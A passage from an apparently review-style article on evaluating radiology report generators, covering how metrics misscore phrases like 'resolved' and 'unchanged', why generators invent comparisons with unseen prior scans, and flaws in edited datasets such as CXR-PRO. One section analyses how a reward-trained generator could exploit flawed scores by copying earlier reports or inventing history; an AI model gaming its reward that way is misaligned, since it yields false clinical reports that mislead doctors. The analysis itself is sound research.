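Under the matching rules of Jain and colleagues, a word matches only if its tag is also the same, and an arrow matches only if its relation is the same and both of its words match.

In candidate A, "right" and "pleural" are tagged as anatomy, and "effusion" and "increased" are tagged as observations that are definitely present. Three arrows link "right" to "pleural", "effusion" to "pleural", and "increased" to "effusion". In candidate B, only "pleural" and "effusion" are tagged, with "effusion" tagged as definitely absent, and one arrow links them.

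The reference could be tagged in two ways. In one, "effusion" and "resolved" are both tagged present, which gives four tagged words and three arrows. In the other, "effusion" is tagged absent and "resolved" has no tag, which gives three tagged words and two arrows.

| Tag for "effusion" in the reference | Part of the score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Words | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| | Arrows | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0/4 = 0 |
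| | **RadGraph F1** | **0.71** | **0.17** |
| Absent | Words | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| | Arrows | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| | **RadGraph F1** | **0.49** | **0.73** |

The ranking reverses here too. Even under the better tagging, A gets almost half marks for naming the correct side of the chest, although the effusion it reports is not present.

### The same exercise with "unchanged"

If the reference is "The cardiac silhouette is unchanged", the candidates "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged" and "The cardiac silhouette is normal" both score 0.80 on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, because each shares four of its five words with the reference. At most one candidate can be correct, and a reader can't tell which from the reference alone.

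An extractor should label this reference "uncertain" for cardiomegaly. But F1 is calculated from yes-or-no labels, so researchers have to convert the label first. *STRIVE* counts only "present" as positive and everything else as negative, following the systems it compares itself with. Under that rule "enlarged" is a false positive, even if the heart has been enlarged for years. Counting uncertain labels as positive would make "enlarged" a true positive and "normal" a false negative. A third option is to leave uncertain labels out, as *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) did when testing image classifiers. That seems the most honest choice for this sentence, since the reference doesn't say whether the heart is enlarged.

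Overlap scores can mislead even when the sentence names a disease and the right answer is clear. Under the labelling rules in *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* (2025), "No change in pneumothorax" means that pneumothorax is present. This is correct, because the air that has leaked around the lung is still there. With that phrase as the reference, the false candidate "No pneumothorax" scores 0.37 on BLEU-1 and 0.67 on ROUGE-L. The true candidate "Pneumothorax persists" scores half as much on both metrics.

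### Tests on deliberately altered reports

One could object that these examples are hand-picked. Several groups have altered reports systematically and recorded what happened to the scores.

Patel and Liu ran the most relevant test, because they altered statements of change specifically. In one version, a script introduced 12 types of error into real reports, and the harmless comparison texts had a word swapped for a synonym. In the other, a language model wrote both the erroneous reports and faithful paraphrases. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless version scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives their chest X-ray results, first for patients from the hospital system whose reports they used to train their own metric and then for an outside collection. (RaTEScore compares medical terms by similarity of meaning, and GREEN asks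 a language model to find errors.)

| Metric | Scripted errors against synonym swaps | Written errors against paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| RaTEScore | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.43 |

The scores near zero mean that RadGraph F1 almost always rated the wrong report higher. However, the second test partly measures tolerance for rewording, because a paraphrase replaces many of the original's words, while a change error can leave nearly all of them in place. The first test is fairer because both versions stay close to the original, and RadGraph F1 did only slightly better than chance on it.

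The errors in edited reports may also differ from those that generators make. Patel and Liu therefore had language models judge whether generated reports for 960 pairs of brain scans described the change correctly. RadGraph F1 scored 0.46 at separating correct reports from incorrect ones, no better than guessing, and GREEN scored 0.59. Radiologists have not yet repeated those judgments.

Other groups altered negation instead. In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made five versions of each of 2,448 real reports. The first was a harmless rewording, the next three turned one, two or all abnormal findings normal, and the last reversed every sentence. BLEU-1 put all five in the right order for 7.7% of reports and ROUGE-L for 2.5%, compared with 0.8% expected from random ordering. The overlap metrics often failed to rank the fully reversed version below the all-normal one, because reversing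 a normal sentence puts disease words back into the text that can match words in the reference.

RadSEM, the metric that Yang and colleagues propose, ordered 81.9% of the reports correctly, but they also designed the test, and its edits suit a metric that compares reports finding by finding. In 597 of 599 examples from another group's test set, RadSEM also scored a faithful rewrite higher than one that reversed the meaning. But it removes comparisons with earlier scans before scoring, so its success with negation is weak evidence about how it would score "resolved".

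Two smaller tests covered other kinds of scan. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), on spinal MRI, reversing negations lowered scores by 6.6%, while harmless paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by the same amount and BLEU by 14.2%. *CTest-Metric* (2026) injected factual errors into CT reports. When a report had many errors, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, but RadGraph F1 fell by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. RadGraph F1 therefore responds to errors in general, and its weakness in Patel and Liu's test is more specific, which fits the lack of any tag for change.

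### When the averages are still useful

These metrics may still be adequate for ranking systems over thousands of reports, which is how researchers mostly use them. Few sentences say that a finding has resolved, and if the resulting scoring errors are rare and affect every system alike, the ranking should stay the same.

Suppose two generators have identical results on most of a test set, with 400 true positives, 100 false positives and 100 false negatives for effusion. Both then describe ten more patients whose effusions have resolved. The first writes "No pleural effusion" each time, and the second writes each time that the effusion persists.

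| How the extractor reads the ten references | First generator (right) | Second generator (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion absent (right) | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Effusion present (wrong) | 0.792 | 0.804 |

The misreading changes the gap by 0.020, which is enough to rank the worse generator first. A system that led by 0.05 would have kept its lead. So the defence holds when the systems' scores are far apart, or when the systems write about change similarly.

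It is much weaker for comparing a longitudinal generator with one that sees a single scan, because the two differ in the sentences that the metrics handle badly. It also doesn't cover "unchanged", which is far more common than "resolved".

Patel and Liu's brain MRI experiments show how much an average score can miss. They trained one version of their generator on the earlier report and both scans, and another on the earlier report alone. Without the scans, agreement with the radiologists about which kinds of change had occurred fell from 0.236 to 0.158, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RadGraph F1 only fell from 0.253 to 0.246, so someone comparing the two versions by that score could easily have concluded that the scans hardly mattered.

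Rankings can also depend on the labels. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from the images alone and, separately, from the reports alone. The choice of labels changed which image classifiers scored best, and for some diseases the best classifier under one set scored badly under the other. The study tested classifiers rather than report generators, and the labels differed for reasons other than misread phrases, but the result weakens the assumption that labelling errors always average out.

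### What a model learns from such a reward

The defence fails if the score becomes a training target. In reinforcement learning, a generator writes a report, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this method to radiology reports. The generator learns from individual scores, so a scoring error that disappears in an average can still make incorrect reports more likely.

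The formulas allow some predictions. Suppose the reward is BLEU-1 and the generator sees one clear X-ray. The radiologist will have written either "No pleural effusion" or "The right pleural effusion has resolved", and the generator can't tell which. If q is the probability of the second sentence, the expected rewards are

"No pleural effusion": (1 − q) + 0.25q

"The right pleural effusion has resolved": q + 0.33(1 − q)

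The "resolved" sentence scores higher than the plain denial once q exceeds about 0.47. A BLEU reward then favours inventing a history, even though both sentences are equally right about today's scan. Below that value the plain denial scores higher, so the reward would not make a generator write "resolved" about every clear X-ray.

A model trained on BLEU would also learn very little about the direction of change. In "The right pleural effusion has ...", the first five words contribute 0.83 to the score and the last adds only 0.17. When the last word is uncertain, the model scores best by choosing the most likely one, which will usually be some form of "unchanged".

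A label reward has a different flaw, which mostly affects longitudinal generators. For a single clear X-ray, "No pleural effusion" still has the highest expected reward, because few references for such images mention a resolved effusion. But a longitudinal generator can detect that earlier fluid is gone and predict that the reference will probably say "resolved". If the extractor labels that as present, "has resolved" and "persists" earn the same reward, and "No pleural effusion", though true, earns less than either. Training would then favor neither true statement over the false "persists".

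RadGraph F1 could reward copying. As a baseline, Patel and Liu submitted each patient's earlier brain MRI report, unaltered, as the new one. On patients from an outside site, the copies scored 0.262, higher than every generator they tested, including their own at 0.205. The copies' agreement with the radiologists about change was 0.022, close to chance. Patel and Liu did not train a model to maximize RadGraph F1, but a model trained that way could easily raise its score by copying the earlier report, if it had access to it, without comparing the scans.

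One possible remedy is to show the model deliberately incorrect reports. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) inserted errors into MIMIC-CXR reports, in one case changing "Severe acute pulmonary edema" to "No pulmonary edema". Rao, Zhang and colleagues suggest using such reports as negative examples in reinforcement learning, or to check metrics. But they put sentences that refer to earlier scans in a "neutral" category, because a program could not judge them without more context. Negative examples for "resolved" would also need the earlier scan or its report.

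## Why do generators describe changes from scans they have not seen?

Report generators describe changes they cannot see because they are trained on reports in which radiologists compare the current scan with an earlier one. The radiologist could look at the prior exam, but the generator usually receives a single image and has to predict the same words. Ordinary training on real reports is enough to produce these false comparisons, even without a faulty reward.

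### What a single image can teach

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, describe the standard training method. At each point in a report, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then penalises it according to the probability it gave to the word the radiologist actually wrote. For a report of T words, the penalty is

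loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | image, earlier words)

Suppose the report so far reads "The right pleural effusion has", and the radiologist's next word was "decreased". Two patients with identical X-rays can have opposite histories, so the model can only learn how often each word follows in reports on similar images. If "decreased" follows in a share q of those reports, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of q.

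The image can contain indirect clues that earlier scans exist. Several tubes and wires suggest a patient in intensive care, who has probably had other X-rays that week. A model can learn from this that the radiologist probably compared the image with an earlier one, but not what the comparison showed.

Some generators, including those of Kang and colleagues, then write the likeliest word at each step, which can make a common phrase appear every time. Suppose radiologists call the heart "unchanged" in 40% of reports, whatever its size, and otherwise write "normal" or "enlarged". For a clearly normal heart, "normal" has a probability of 0.6, so the model writes that. For a borderline heart that is equally likely to be either, "normal" and "enlarged" get 0.3 each and "unchanged" gets 0.4, so the model writes "unchanged" because it fits both possibilities. If real reports follow this pattern,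 invented comparisons will be most common when the image is hard to read, which is also when a doctor most needs to know the current state.

Some training reports give a generator almost nothing to learn except statements of change. *MAIRA-1* (Hyland and colleagues, 2023) includes one whose findings amount to "Compared to the prior exam there is no significant interval change." The paper calls descriptions of change an expected failure of a generator trained on single images. In one example, its generator described a patient's pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) as "new compared to the prior study", although it had not been given a prior study.

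### How common comparisons are in the training text

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 comparison words, as a first step towards deleting references to earlier scans. At least one of the words appeared in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. "Change" occurs in 46.2% of reports, "unchanged" in 28.5% and "stable" in 19.0%, compared with 9.6% for "improve" and 7.5% for "worse". When a model makes a comparison without having seen the earlier scan, it will therefore usually report no change.

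The count includes some phrases that are not comparisons, such as "degenerative changes" and "emphysematous changes". It also misses some comparisons, because the list lacks "resolved", "cleared" and "new". The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, and a different method gives almost the same total. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify whether the findings section of a report mentions a comparison. The model was right on 98 of 100 MIMIC-CXR reports, and it gave an overall rate of about 75%.

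The same researchers ran the most informative experiment on the cause. MAIRA-2 is a longitudinal generator. Besides the earlier image and report, it receives the current report's "Comparison" section, where the radiologist lists the earlier exams consulted. They tested three versions on 2,181 X-rays of patients who had a prior exam:

| Information about earlier exams in training | The same information in testing | Generated reports that mention a comparison |
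|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 85.6% |
| No | No | 75.8% |
| Yes | No | 38.6% |

The radiologists' reports on these X-rays mention a comparison 91.8% of the time. The version that never received earlier exams wrote comparisons at almost exactly the dataset's average rate, as expected from the argument about q. The version in the last row had learned to associate comparisons with earlier exams, so it wrote fewer when those exams were missing.

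*LLM-RG4* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides a likely explanation for why it still wrote so many. The team selected MIMIC-CXR examinations with one frontal image and no earlier exam in the dataset, and 39.9% of the training reports still mentioned a comparison. Presumably the radiologist had a scan that the dataset doesn't include. A longitudinal generator trained on such cases learns that comparisons are fairly common even without a prior exam. The two figures, 39.9% and 38.6%, may be close partly by luck, since the two teams used different detectors and selected patients differently. But training only on patients' first recorded scans would clearly not remove the problem.

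In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by mapping which parts of the image a generator weighted most as it wrote each word. For "endotracheal", which describes a tube in the windpipe, the weight was concentrated on the windpipe. For "unchanged" and "stable", it was spread over the background or fell on medical devices. Li and colleagues conclude that these words come from habits of language rather than the image. The maps are consistent with that explanation, but they are only a few chosen examples. The weight on devices may also be meaningful, because devices suggest that the patient has had earlier scans.

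### Three cases that read the same

A reader can't tell from a comparison alone which of these produced it:

- **No prior exam exists.** This is the patient's first scan, so there is nothing to compare it with.
- **A prior exam exists, but the generator did not receive it.** The comparison is a guess.
- **The generator received the prior exam and misdescribed the change.** It had the evidence and got it wrong.

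Only the first two are invented comparisons. The second is much more common in tests on MIMIC-CXR, because 88.6% of the test cases that Bannur and colleagues used have a prior exam. An invented comparison can therefore easily be true by chance, especially if it is "unchanged".

Ramesh and colleagues print a case in which this happened. The radiologist had found a slightly enlarged, unchanged heart and an increasing opacity at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia. Three early generators described the same X-ray:

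| Generator | Invented comparison | Compared with the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | "The cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable" | True of the heart, but omits that it is enlarged |
| M2 Trans | "Heart size remains mildly enlarged" | True |
| CXR-RePaiR | Severe enlargement of the heart "may have progressed" | False |

M2 Trans was right about the heart without access to the earlier scan. But it also reported no focal consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or pus), so it missed the probable pneumonia, the one important change. CXR-RePaiR retrieves the sentences that best match the image from a collection of real reports instead of composing its own, so "may have progressed" was originally written about another patient.

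### How often current models do it

Published rates range from almost no reports to nearly all of them, partly because researchers count different things. Wang and colleagues counted reports with any content that a single image cannot support, including comparisons and mentions of past procedures or other views. They found such content in 77.9% of reports from R2Gen, 91.7% from R2GenGPT and 54.9% from CheXagent. The rate was 1.5% for their own generator, which was trained on text that matched its inputs.

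Kang and colleagues provide the clearest figures for a 2025 model. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on single images and searched its output for 33 terms such as "new", "stable" and "resolved". At least one appeared in 22.9% of the findings sections and 43.8% of the impressions. Impressions may have the higher rate because radiologists use them to summarise what has changed. When the researchers trained the model with earlier exams and other clinical context, then withheld all of it in testing, the rates fell to 10.7% and 25.8%. MAIRA-2 showed the same pattern. These figures include some harmless uses, such as "increased" meaning "more than normal".

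In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three chest radiologists judged reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They marked any information that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as comparisons, the patient's history or measurements. They found such information in 5.4% to 17.4% of reports from four openly available models, but in only 0.3% from AIRead, a commercial model. Near-zero rates are therefore possible, though the study's two senior authors are affiliated with the company that makes AIRead.

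The two 2026 studies suggest that the problem persists. In Li and colleagues' examples, a generator called BiomedGPT wrote that an effusion "has increased since", followed by a placeholder for a date, copying the radiologists' format without having a date to put in it. Li and colleagues count 0.22 comparison sentences per BiomedGPT report on MIMIC-CXR. This is probably too low, because a related score that uses the same word list is zero for printed examples that contain "stable" and "unchanged".

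*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new model and a baseline on 22 examinations from a Chinese hospital. Two physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the baseline's reports and 9 of the new model's. The difference is large, but the sample is tiny, and the study was not a formal blinded comparison.

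These rates measure how often generators describe a change without access to the earlier scan. They count descriptions that happen to be correct as well as false ones, so they don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong.

### What each phrase can lead a doctor to do

The harm depends on the phrase. "The pneumonia has resolved" adds an invented disease to the patient's history. If the patient returns with a cough, a doctor may then suspect a recurrence. The next radiologist, or a longitudinal generator that receives the report as its prior exam, may also repeat the false history.

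"Unchanged" doesn't describe the current state, so the doctor has to rely on the last report. If that report described the heart as normal and the heart has since grown, an invented "unchanged" hides the enlargement. An invented "unchanged effusion" can hide a doubling of the fluid. Li and colleagues warn that a false "stable" can delay treatment.

A doctor who reads "improved" might conclude that the treatment is working, and so continue an antibiotic that is failing or send the patient home too early. "Worse" or "new" might lead the doctor to order procedures the patient does not need.

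These are plausible arguments, not measured outcomes. The nearest thing to a measurement is Lim and colleagues' study, whose readers also rated how much editing each report needed and whether it had missed something important:

| Written by | Content the image could not provide | Serious, unacceptable miss | Usable with minor edits at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
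| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |

Usability falls steadily as serious misses rise, but it tracks unsupported content much less closely. MAIRA-2 had the most unsupported content and was still more usable than MedVersa or Lingshu. This is partly because readers were told to consider detection errors when rating usability. It may also be because a reader can delete a spurious comparison in seconds but has to look at the image again to find a missed disease. However, these readers knew they were judging single images, and a busy doctor who assumes the comparison is real has no reason to delete it. Lim and colleagues did not time the editing or track patient outcomes.

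### Why the scores don't discourage it

When researchers score a generator against unedited reference reports, an invented comparison can earn credit for matching a real one. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the radiologist wrote "Hilar contours are also stable" about the region where the large vessels and airways enter the lungs. Their generator, which had no earlier image, wrote "Hilar contours are stable". That sentence scores 0.78 on BLEU-1, while "Hilar contours are normal", which a single image could support, would score 0.58.

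Wang and colleagues show that this can change a ranking. They scored generators against the original reports and against versions from which a language model had removed unsupported content:

| Generator | Reports with unsupported content | BLEU-1, original references | BLEU-1, cleaned references |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 91.7% | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| LLM-RG4 | 1.5% | 0.377 | 0.498 |

The generator that almost always includes unsupported content scores slightly higher than LLM-RG4 against the original references but far lower against the cleaned ones. The second comparison isn't neutral either, because LLM-RG4 learned from reports cleaned by the same process and probably matches their style as well as their content.

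Bannur and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The version of MAIRA-2 that mentioned comparisons in 75.8% of its reports scored 33.9 on ROUGE-L, while the version that did so in 38.6% scored 27.3. But the second version was also missing information it was trained to use, and its findings were less accurate, so the comparisons explain only an unknown part of the gap.

The problem also affects clinical metrics such as RadCliQ. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote reference reports in different styles while keeping the medical content, and radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewrites would not change a patient's care. Shortening the normal findings alone changed which of nine generators came first on RadCliQ. Jeong and colleagues did not vary comparisons with earlier scans, but these are also a matter of reporting practice, and are far more common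 in MIMIC-CXR than in some other collections of reports. Lim and colleagues, for example, had to exclude only 19 emergency patients from their study because of comparisons in their reports.

Label scores can miss unsupported comparisons entirely. In Fan and colleagues' 22 examinations, physicians found unsupported comparisons in more than twice as many of the baseline's reports as the new model's, yet the baseline's CheXbert F1 was slightly higher, at 0.099 against 0.071. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the scores don't show that the baseline was better at finding disease.

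## What happens when references to earlier scans are deleted from the training reports?

Generators invent comparisons because the reports they learn from are full of them. In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues tried removing the comparisons from those reports. Their software deleted about two thirds of the comparison words in MIMIC-CXR, and a system they retrained on the edited text scored slightly higher than before. But deleting words can reverse the meaning of a report. In one report from their released dataset, the radiologist wrote that a patient's pulmonary edema had resolved, but the edited text describes the edema as present.

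### Two editors

The researchers chose 103 reports that together included all 18 of their comparison words, and wrote a version of each without references to earlier scans. For example, they shortened "No interval change from yesterday. Tubes and lines in adequate position." to "Tubes and lines in adequate position." They set aside a fifth of these reports, about 21, for testing and used the other 82 or so for training.

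Their first editor, GILBERT, only deletes words. It is a version of BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and it labels every word in a report KEEP or REMOVE. In "hilar prominence suggestive of pulmonary hypertension, unchanged", it should remove "unchanged" and keep the rest.

The second editor uses two models to rewrite sentences that refer to an earlier scan. FilBERT, also based on BioBERT, flags the sentences, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, rewords them by following 29 examples in its prompt. Flagging sentences first was meant to save money. The researchers estimated that running GPT-3 on every sentence in MIMIC-CXR would cost $92,000, compared with $16,560 for only the flagged ones. GPT-3 worked best on one sentence at a time, which kept costs simple but meant that it could not use the rest of the report to fill in missing information.

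To compare the editors, the researchers calculated F1 over deleted words, counting a word as a true positive if both the editor and the human deleted it. GILBERT scored 0.84, and FilBERT with GPT-3 scored 0.56. GILBERT was also cheaper, so they used it for the whole collection.

The measure is a little unfair to GPT-3. For "Again seen are heterogeneous opacities at the right base", the human version drops only "again", which leaves the awkward "Seen are heterogeneous opacities". GPT-3 also dropped "seen are", which reads better, but the extra deletions count against it. GPT-3 also made real mistakes, such as leaving "No significant interval change" in place.

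A more serious problem is that F1 ignores words the editor should have added. A correct rewrite of "The previously seen effusion has resolved" is "No effusion", which deletes five of the six words and adds "no". An editor that deletes the same five words and adds nothing leaves "effusion", the opposite of the truth, and still gets an F1 of 1. GILBERT cannot write "no effusion" because it can't add words. The best it can do is delete the whole sentence or leave "resolved" in place. GPT-3 could in principle have written the correct version, but none of the published examples of its edits involves a finding that had resolved.

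### What changed in the text

After GILBERT's edits, the number of comparison words fell from 259,376 to 82,074, or by 68%. The reduction varied a great deal from word to word:

| Word | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "again" | 8,171 | 247 | 97% |
| "worse" | 9,651 | 490 | 95% |
| "previous" | 20,271 | 2,921 | 86% |
| "stable" | 23,837 | 9,191 | 61% |
| "unchanged" | 30,915 | 12,956 | 58% |
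| "change" | 58,213 | 26,403 | 55% |
| "removal" | 6,445 | 6,048 | 6% |

Many of the surviving uses of "change" are in harmless phrases like "degenerative changes", which GILBERT correctly kept. But "unchanged" and "stable" still occur 22,147 times, and those uses can't be explained the same way. In *CXR-PRO*, the released dataset, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) describe the edits as removing "nearly all" references to earlier scans, which is an overstatement. The count also excludes "resolved", which isn't one of the 18 words.

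### What changed in the scores

The researchers then retrained CXR-RePaiR, the system that copies sentences from real reports, and called the new version CXR-ReDonE. It converts the X-ray and each candidate text into lists of numbers, and picks the text whose list best matches the image's. It can return a whole report or build one from up to three separate sentences. (The new version also uses a more recent model for the matching.)

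For the test, a radiologist and two fourth-year medical students removed or rewrote the comparisons in 2,188 reference reports; the preprint gives the number as 2,192. The table shows scores after training on the original reports and after training on the edited ones. "CheXbert similarity" compares CheXbert's internal representations of the two texts rather than its final labels.

| Text retrieved | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 |
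|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.2083 → 0.2160 | 0.3410 → 0.3601 | 0.0895 → 0.0925 |
| One sentence | 0.2129 → 0.2159 | 0.3880 → 0.3967 | 0.0838 → 0.0864 |
| Two sentences | 0.2292 → 0.2351 | 0.3822 → 0.3859 | 0.1045 → 0.1056 |
| Three sentences | 0.2179 → 0.2254 | 0.3710 → 0.3779 | 0.1083 → 0.1112 |

All twelve scores rose slightly. The abstract describes the rise in BERTScore from 0.2292 to 0.2351 as a "2.57% absolute improvement", but 2.57% is the relative improvement. The absolute improvement is 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all of those for RadGraph F1. The effect still looks real because all twelve scores rose, although they come from the same test reports and so aren't independent.

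The improvement may be mostly in wording. The experts had removed comparisons from the reference reports, so a system that writes fewer comparisons will resemble those reports more closely even if it is no better at recognising disease. RadGraph F1, which depends more on the findings than BERTScore does, improved by at most 0.003.

Ramesh and colleagues also conclude that CXR-ReDonE invents far fewer comparisons. They give sample outputs but no count. The conclusion is almost certainly true, though, because the system copies its text from the edited collection and so can't produce a comparison that GILBERT has deleted. A generator that composes its own sentences could still invent comparisons. Cleaning the collection without changing the model might have worked just as well, but the study did not test that.

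Some references to the past still appear. One sample output from the retrained system mentions "a known right hilar mass". The word "known", which isn't on the list of 18, implies that somebody had found the mass earlier.

### When deletion reverses the meaning

Deleting a comparison is usually safe, because the finding is present on the current scan in every class of change except "resolved". For example, GILBERT correctly shortened "large bilateral pleural effusions but decreased since previous" to "large bilateral pleural effusions". But if the finding has resolved, deleting the comparison removes the only sign that the disease is gone.

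The released dataset shows that this risk is real. It contains 371,951 impressions edited by GILBERT, one for each image. The first rows, which cover 54 examinations of 12 patients, are visible in rajpurkarlab's *CXR PRO*, a preview on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The original wording of most of these reports appears in *ReXErr-v1*, the dataset that pairs MIMIC-CXR reports with deliberately incorrect versions. Here are some of the edits:

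| Radiologist's wording | After GILBERT | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Interval resolution of previously seen mild pulmonary edema with trace bilateral pleural effusions" | "Mild pulmonary edema with trace bilateral pleural effusions" | Resolved edema becomes present |
| "Mild pulmonary edema has not resolved" | "Mild pulmonary edema resolved" | Present edema becomes resolved |
| "There are no new areas of consolidation" | "There are no areas of consolidation" | Rules out old consolidation too |
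| "Stable chest radiograph" | "Chest radiograph" | No content left |
| "pleural effusions have resolved" | "pleural effusions resolved" | Still true, still a comparison |

The first row shows the predicted error. There is little doubt about what the radiologist meant, because the findings section of the same report says that the edema "has essentially resolved". GILBERT deleted everything that expressed the change and left a fluent but false sentence.

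The second row is a reversal in the other direction, which is harder to predict. GILBERT seems to have learned to delete the small words before a change word and keep the change word. It turned "is stable" into "stable", "have resolved" into "resolved" and "have slightly decreased" into "decreased". When it did the same to "has not resolved", it deleted the "not" along with the "has".

The third edit is the easiest to overlook because "no new consolidation" and "no consolidation" are both ordinary phrases, and nothing in the edited sentence suggests that a word is missing. The edited sentence may be true of this patient, but the original impression doesn't establish that.

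At least three of the 54 original impressions mention whether something had resolved, and GILBERT reversed the meaning of two. Three is far too few to estimate an error rate, and the 54 are the first rows of a file, not a random sample. Nobody appears to have published an error count for the whole dataset. Its documentation warns users that some sentences are ungrammatical but doesn't mention that the meaning of some has been reversed.

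The ungrammatical sentences are easy to find. One impression, about nodules in both lungs, now ends "Findings metastases, the lung bases the abdomen and pelvis day." In another, the closing statement that nothing else had changed since an earlier X-ray that day is now just "Day." These errors probably do less harm than the reversals, since any reader can tell that something is wrong.

When an edit reverses a report's meaning, a generator trains on a wrong answer. The first edit in the table pairs an X-ray on which the edema has gone with the words "mild pulmonary edema". The damage to CXR-ReDonE is less direct, because it might later attach that sentence to a patient who does have edema, where it would be correct. But it also learned to match images with text from such pairs. A handful of these pairs among 371,951 would hardly matter. If GILBERT mishandles most statements of resolution, however,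 the errors all fall on patients who have recently recovered, and a model could learn to report disease on their scans. Resolved findings are rare enough that this would barely change the average scores.

### Why "heart size is stable" has no correct edit

Some sentences can't be rewritten correctly from the text alone. Under their instructions, the experts could delete "no interval change from prior CT" entirely, but were asked to replace "heart size is stable" with the heart's current state, for example "heart size is abnormal". That replacement is correct only if the heart was already abnormal, and the original wording fits a normal heart equally well.

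If a report says that the heart is unchanged but doesn't give its size anywhere, the honest choice is to delete the sentence. The human editors of the 103 reports did this with "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged", while GILBERT left the fragment "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), GPT-4 did the editing and also deleted lines such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". Deletion avoids a false statement, but if training reports often omit the heart because it hasn't changed, a generator can learn to omit it too. A reader then can't tell whether the heart is normal or the model skipped it.

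Even experts can lose information that depends on time when they edit reports. One of the expert-edited references describes opacity "sparing the left mid and lower lung zone" and then, after a second "AP chest" heading, "near confluence of opacification in the left lung". The original probably described two X-rays taken at different times. Without the dates, the two descriptions seem to contradict each other about a single image, and no generator could match both.

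### Who has used edited reports since

The idea of deleting comparisons spread slowly, even within the same research group. *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Jeong, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group's next retrieval system, X-REM. The paper cites the 2022 study on invented content but describes no step that removes comparisons from the MIMIC-CXR reports used for both training and retrieval. On impressions, X-REM had a BERTScore of 0.287, against 0.193 for CXR-RePaiR. The test references differ from those of the 2022 study, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but better matching seems to have improved the scores much more than editing the reports did.

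X-REM's evaluation may also show why unedited reports are awkward for testing. Four radiologists compared single images with reports without knowing where each report came from. They found no errors in 18% of X-REM's reports, 9% of CXR-RePaiR's and only 34% of those written by radiologists. References to earlier scans may partly explain the 34%, since nobody can confirm "unchanged" from one image, but the study doesn't break the errors down by type.

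*LaB-RAG* (2024) still used the older CXR-ReDonE as a benchmark, running the released version alongside other generators. CXR-ReDonE retrieved from a collection of whole edited reports.

By then, large language models were doing most of the editing. Microsoft researchers helped to develop the report generator LLaVA-Rad, for which GPT-4 was used to reorganise the MIMIC-CXR reports, partly to keep references to earlier images out of the training text. According to *LLaVA-Rad MIMIC-CXR Annotations*, this added 237,073 pairs of images and text to the training data. Models like GPT-4 can add words as well as delete them, so they can turn "the effusion has resolved" into "no effusion". They may not do so reliably, and they can't recover a heart size that isn't in the text.

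LLaVA-Rad is still in use. *RadRef* (2026) proposes a way to score generated reports without a reference report, and in November 2026 tested it on the output of two public generators, LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-2. MAIRA-2 was trained on reports with many comparisons to earlier scans and LLaVA-Rad on reports with fewer, so reference reports that still contain comparisons would probably favor MAIRA-2. A metric that needs no reference report avoids this bias.

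Other researchers have edited only the test reports. *MedHEval* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by medical models, used GPT-4 to remove findings taken from the patient's history in 500 MIMIC-CXR reports, and kept 490 after people checked them. The check matters because the benchmark then runs CheXbert on the reports. If an edit turned a resolved effusion into a present one, CheXbert would label it as present, and a generator that correctly described a clear lung would seem to have missed an effusion. Wang and colleagues' cleaned references, which changed the ranking of two generators, carry the same risk.

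### The objection that comparison is part of the job

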